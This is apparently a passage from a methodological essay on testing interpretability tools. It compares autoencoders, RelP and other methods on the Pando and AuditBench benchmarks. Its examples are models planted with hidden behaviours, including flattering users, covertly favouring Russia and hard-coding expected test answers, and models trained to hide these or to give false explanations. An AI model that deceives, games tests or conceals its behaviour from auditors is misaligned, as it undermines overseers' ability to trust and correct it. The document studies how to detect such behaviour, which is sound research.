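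On several of the Stack Exchange forums, the autoencoders came close to LoRA's score. Two controls suggest that the selected latents were better. Random latents with their old labels scored about as poorly as in the original test, so the new procedure didn't raise every score. The selected latents also beat random ones when both sets kept their old labels, so easier concepts can't explain the whole gain.

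Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, though, so they were probably easier. LoRA might have improved on them too, but its score came from the original test. Prompting, the only rival the reply tested on the new concepts, still beat the autoencoders. The reply therefore doesn't establish the claim in its subtitle. It also reports a failure to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different collection of autoencoders.

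The score has faults that could affect the comparison. In one case, a model steered toward "training" drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge gave the response 0 for the concept. In a trial with students, Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge favored one method, but the trial was too small to rule that out.

Neither reply overturns the original findings that prompting steers better than autoencoders and that an automated label is a poor guide to which latent to use. The replies do refute the broader conclusion that autoencoder latents are generally bad at steering. Settling whether well-chosen latents can beat LoRA or ReFT-r1 would require testing them all on the same concepts, with the same judge and equal tuning.

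### How wide a negative verdict can be

The fifth check asks what a failure rules out once the other explanations are gone. Wider verdicts need more varied evidence.

| What the verdict rejects | Evidence needed | What the three tests support |
|---|---|---|
| One trained autoencoder for one job | A sound test on which something else succeeds | The original Gemma Scope autoencoders lose information needed to detect harmful requests |
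| An architecture | Failures across many well-tuned autoencoders and several models | No architecture is ruled out |
| A way of using autoencoders | Failures across many tasks, with rivals that receive equal care | Adding small probes on latents rarely improves classification; automated labels are a poor way to choose latents for steering |
| The aim of finding features without labels | Failures of many different methods, on tasks that require finding something unknown | Very little |

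Fine-tuning shows why the first row is so narrow. The same architecture detected harmful requests much better after training on more suitable text, so part of the original failure came from the training data. The failure Jørgensen and Hansen found on Llama is hard to assign to any row because the language model and the autoencoders both changed.

The last row is wide because all three tests named the concept in advance, and most of the rival methods could learn from labeled examples. People want unsupervised methods mainly for finding things they didn't know to look for. Success on the three tests would have been encouraging, but a supervised method can be better at recognizing a known concept even if an autoencoder is better at revealing unknown ones. The replies on steering don't settle this either. Jørgensen and Hansen used directions that an autoencoder had learned without labels, but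 they needed labels to choose among them.

The closest evidence on discovery comes from finding flaws in datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed, using a latent, that AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a period more often than human-written ones. Another latent led them to examine a standard grammar dataset, where a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. They then showed that logistic regression could also reveal both problems.

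This shows that autoencoders weren't necessary, but the researchers already knew what to look for when they turned to logistic regression. A fairer test would be to plant flaws in several datasets and give each tool to a separate team that doesn't know what the flaws are. If the teams with autoencoders found no more flaws than the others, that would count against the claim that autoencoders are especially good for discovery, but not against other unsupervised methods.

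## After a method passes

A pass on a best-case test shows that a method can work with help. The next step is to remove that help one piece at a time, so that a later failure shows which piece the method depended on.

| Help | How to withdraw it | What a new failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A known target | Don't tell the user what to look for | The method can confirm a suspicion but not raise one |
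| Clean labels | Make a known share of the labels wrong | The method needs accurate labels |
| Familiar data | Change the topic, the format or the kind of behavior | The method relied on something specific to the original data |
| A simple rule | Plant rules with more parts | The method, or the person using it, can't combine several parts |
| A cooperative model | Train the model to explain nothing, or to explain itself falsely | The method was repeating the model's own account |

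Some experiments described earlier already removed one of these advantages. Attribution maps did little to help people notice signals planted in images when they didn't already suspect them, and some deception probes failed on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

The oracle and the control need new scores after every change, because a change can make the task harder for any method. If a method falls from 90% to 70% while the oracle falls from 95% to 75%, the method is still only 5 points behind the oracle.

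Testing every combination of five kinds of help would take 2⁵ = 32 runs. A shorter plan takes seven: one with all the help, five that each leave out one kind, and one with none. If the method fails only when it has no help, it needs some of the help but no particular kind, and the researchers can add kinds back until it works again.

### Models that explain themselves, stay silent or mislead

*Pando* removes two kinds of help, the simple rule and the cooperative model. It fine-tunes Gemma 2 2B into 720 models that answer yes-or-no questions about car purchases, movie choices or policy violations. Each model follows its own decision tree, which tests one to four of ten named fields. For example, a model might answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. A third of the models learned to add a faithful explanation, a third to give only the answer, and a third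 to give a false explanation that cites fields the real rule doesn't use.

An AI agent then had to predict each model's decisions. GPT-5.1 looked at ten decisions and wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied this rule to 90 new cases. In some runs, GPT-5.1 also received one method's output for the same ten cases.

Two of the methods, a plain gradient map and RelP, were gradient-based. RelP changes the gradient calculation using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. The others included labeled autoencoder latents, the logit lens and circuit tracing. The logit lens shows the words an intermediate activation would produce if the model stopped there, and circuit tracing maps how features influence one another and the output. One black-box method started the model's answer with a phrase such as "yes, because" and let the model finish the sentence.

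The table shows accuracy on new decisions, averaged over 240 models per column.

| Added to the ten decisions | Faithful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Autoencoder latents | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
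| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when the model was honest, but did worse than the baseline when it was not. The gradient methods still helped when explanations were absent or false, beating the baseline by 2.6 to 4.7 points. Autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably help in any column. Every model followed its rule on more than 95% of the cases used to check it, so the ceiling was high, and all the methods fell far short of it.

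The baseline could have been stronger. The researchers also wrote a program that generated random decision trees, kept those that fit the ten decisions, and predicted new cases by a vote among them. Without access to the model's internals, it scored 76.3%, 77.1% and 78.5% in the three columns, nearly matching RelP on the models with false explanations. The program had an advantage because it was built around the fact that the rule was a tree, but its scores show that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the ten decisions.

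This affects how to read a theorem in the paper. Let I be the mutual information, in natural units, between a method's output and the model's decision on a new case, given everything else the predictor knows. The most that the output can add to the accuracy of the best possible predictor is

√(I / 2)

A gain of 4.7 points therefore requires I to be at least 2 × 0.047², or about 0.0044. But GPT-5.1 isn't the best possible predictor, so a method's output might make it more accurate just by helping it use the ten decisions better, without adding any information.

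There is more direct evidence for RelP. On the car-buying models, whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% for the plain gradient, but less than 2.5% for the logit lens and the autoencoder methods. RelP gave color an average score of 10.0 when the decision depended on it and 1.8 when it didn't. With one autoencoder method, the latents' labels mentioned the car's condition about 123 times when it mattered and 110 times when it didn't, and they never mentioned color. These labels mostly reflected what the text was about, regardless of how the model used it.

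### When the rule gets harder

The next table shows the results for models without explanations as the rules grew. Field F1 measures how closely the fields in the agent's rule match those that affect the decision.

| Fields in the tree | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, RelP | Field F1, baseline | Field F1, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
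| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

With four fields, RelP improved field F1 by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6. It helped the agent find the right fields, but not the rest of the rule. A four-field tree contains 2⁴ − 1 = 15 separate tests, many with their own thresholds, and the agent saw only ten decisions. Giving the agent the true fields would show how much its predictions could still improve with better field scores.

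The number of fields is only a rough guide to difficulty. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the car-buying models. Some branches of a tree lead to the same answer, which makes a test pointless. Half of the two-field trees and a tenth of the three-field trees gave the same answers as a one-field rule on all 100 cases. Even for four-field trees, the best one-field rule was right 70.5% of the time on average, more than any agent achieved. (This rule had the unfair advantage of being the best fit to all 100 answers.)

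Wang and colleagues also ran the RelP agent five times on one three-field model, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Even if every model varied this much, an average over 240 models would have a standard error of only about 1 point. RelP's gain of 4.7 points is therefore unlikely to be noise alone, but one-point differences between the other methods mean little.

### Why the failures count for more than the successes

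One of the benchmark's creators advises trusting its negative results more than its positive ones. The gradient methods had an advantage they may lack in real use. Each field has its own words in the prompt, so adding up the gradient scores over the words for the price gives a score for price. A real model might base a decision on the writer's tone or apparent intentions, which aren't contained in any particular words.

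The failures are also limited as evidence, because the creators did not tune the autoencoders, the logit lens or circuit tracing to the fine-tuned models. They made this choice partly to limit cost and partly to keep the comparison fair. The results count against using these tools off the shelf, but an autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned models might do better.

The creators mixed general text into some models' training to keep them closer to the original, and the tools still didn't clearly help. But the mixing may not have worked as intended. In the six mixed models that Wang and colleagues checked, conversation quality was 19% to 38% below the original model's, compared with 10% to 15% below for unmixed models with trees of the same size.

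They also retrained the 80 models with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This preserved the models' general abilities better. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage from fine-tuning may have caused some of the logit lens's failures.

### Unequal budgets in AuditBench

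In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested methods without telling the investigator what to look for. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. When the agent could only chat with the model, its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. Tools that used a second model to write many varied prompts raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, higher than any white-box tool did.

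The tools were not compared on equal terms, however. The agent could aim the prompt-writing tools at whatever it suspected, while the autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles (language models that describe activations in words) used the same 50 generic prompts for every model. If a model favors Russia only in discussions of foreign policy, generic prompts may never trigger the behavior. *Pando* avoids this problem by giving every method the same ten cases.

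Differences in budget can't explain all the results. The auditing tool Petri held conversations based on 106 scenarios, but agents that received its findings succeeded only 30.9% of the time. Steering the model toward honesty used the agent's own prompts, yet lowered success to 22.3%. A fairer comparison would run the autoencoder and the other fixed-prompt tools on the prompts the second model wrote.

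Sometimes the tool's output contained the evidence and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. After a failure like this, a tester should check whether the answer was in the tool's output before attributing the failure to the tool.

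The agents' success also depended on how the researchers planted the behavior. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behavior from documents describing it. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to have one of three harmless habits, such as bringing up Italian food, using up to seven training methods. How easily tools could detect a habit varied greatly between training methods, even when the models showed it about equally often. Habits were usually much harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model. An interpretability method that passes on one set of these models should therefore also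 be tested on models trained to show the same behavior in other ways.

### Does the model compute the planted rule?

A model trained to follow a rule might reach the right answers in a way the experimenter didn't intend. *Pando* checked each model on 2,000 new cases. It also changed each field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the answer changed more than 1% of the time. These checks show which rule describes the model's behavior, but not how the model computes its answers.

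For example, suppose a model should answer 1 only if logging is off (a = 1) and risk is high (b = 1). Two small networks can do this with a single hidden unit h:

First network: h = max(0, a + b − 1), output = h

Second network: h = max(0, a − b), output = a − h

Both networks give the right answer for all four inputs. The hidden unit h is on in the first network when both conditions hold, and in the second when logging is off but risk is low. A correct label for h in one network is therefore wrong in the other, and no test of the outputs alone can distinguish the networks. Setting h to zero can distinguish them, because the first network then always answers 0, while the second answers 1 whenever logging is off.

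This happens in trained networks too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) swapped hidden units' activations between inputs in 30 networks that were all 100% accurate on the same task, and found that such networks can use different circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits, each with several interpretations, can fit the behavior of even one small network.

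The objection matters less for claims that a method helps an agent predict the model's decisions, since a method that correctly reveals an unexpected mechanism should still do that. It is more serious for a claim that a method finds the model's actual circuit, because the model may not use the planted tree that the method's findings are checked against.

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to get a more reliable answer key. Researchers can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, or use training that forces the network to follow a chosen mechanism. Compiled weights look very different from ordinary ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) uses the second approach to build transformers that have a known circuit but whose weights and activations resemble those of ordinary models. Even so, ordinary training might never have produced the chosen circuit.

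### A ladder for RelP

Suppose the claim is that RelP helps an agent identify the fields behind a decision. Field F1 measures this better than accuracy, which also depends on finding thresholds. The baseline should be the tree-voting program, which had a higher average field F1 than the agent without tools. The first three rows of the table use results from *Pando*, and the others are tests to run next.

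| Step | Change | RelP's lead in field F1, or the test to run | What losing the lead would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two-field trees, no explanations | 90.2 − 76.2 = 14.0 | RelP fails even with most of the help |
| 2 | Four-field trees | 56.7 − 45.0 = 11.7 | RelP can't handle several fields at once |
| 3 | False explanations, trees of all sizes | 75.6 − 70.7 = 4.9 | Learning to mislead changes what RelP measures |
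| 4 | Another training method | Plant the same trees with DPO | RelP relied on traces of the first method |
| 5 | Imperfect labels | Record one of the ten decisions wrongly | The agent trusts the labels over RelP |
| 6 | Fields without their own words | Replace the price with hints spread through the text | RelP needs fields that line up with words |
| 7 | An unknown target | Don't give the agent a list of fields | RelP can confirm a suspected field but not reveal a new one |

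Across trees of all sizes, RelP led the program by 10.4 points for models without explanations, so false explanations seem to have cut its lead in step 3 by 5.5 points. But about half of this change came from the program, whose score rose from 68.0 to 70.7. The program never reads explanations, so it probably did better because the models with false explanations happened to have easier trees. Planting the same trees in both groups would remove this difference.

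Steps 4 to 7 should each start from step 1, make only the change listed, and include an oracle agent that knows the relevant fields. If RelP loses its lead at step 6 while the oracle still predicts decisions well, the likely cause is that the fields no longer have their own words. If the oracle fails too, the hints are probably too vague for anyone to use, and the tester should make them clearer before drawing any conclusion about RelP.
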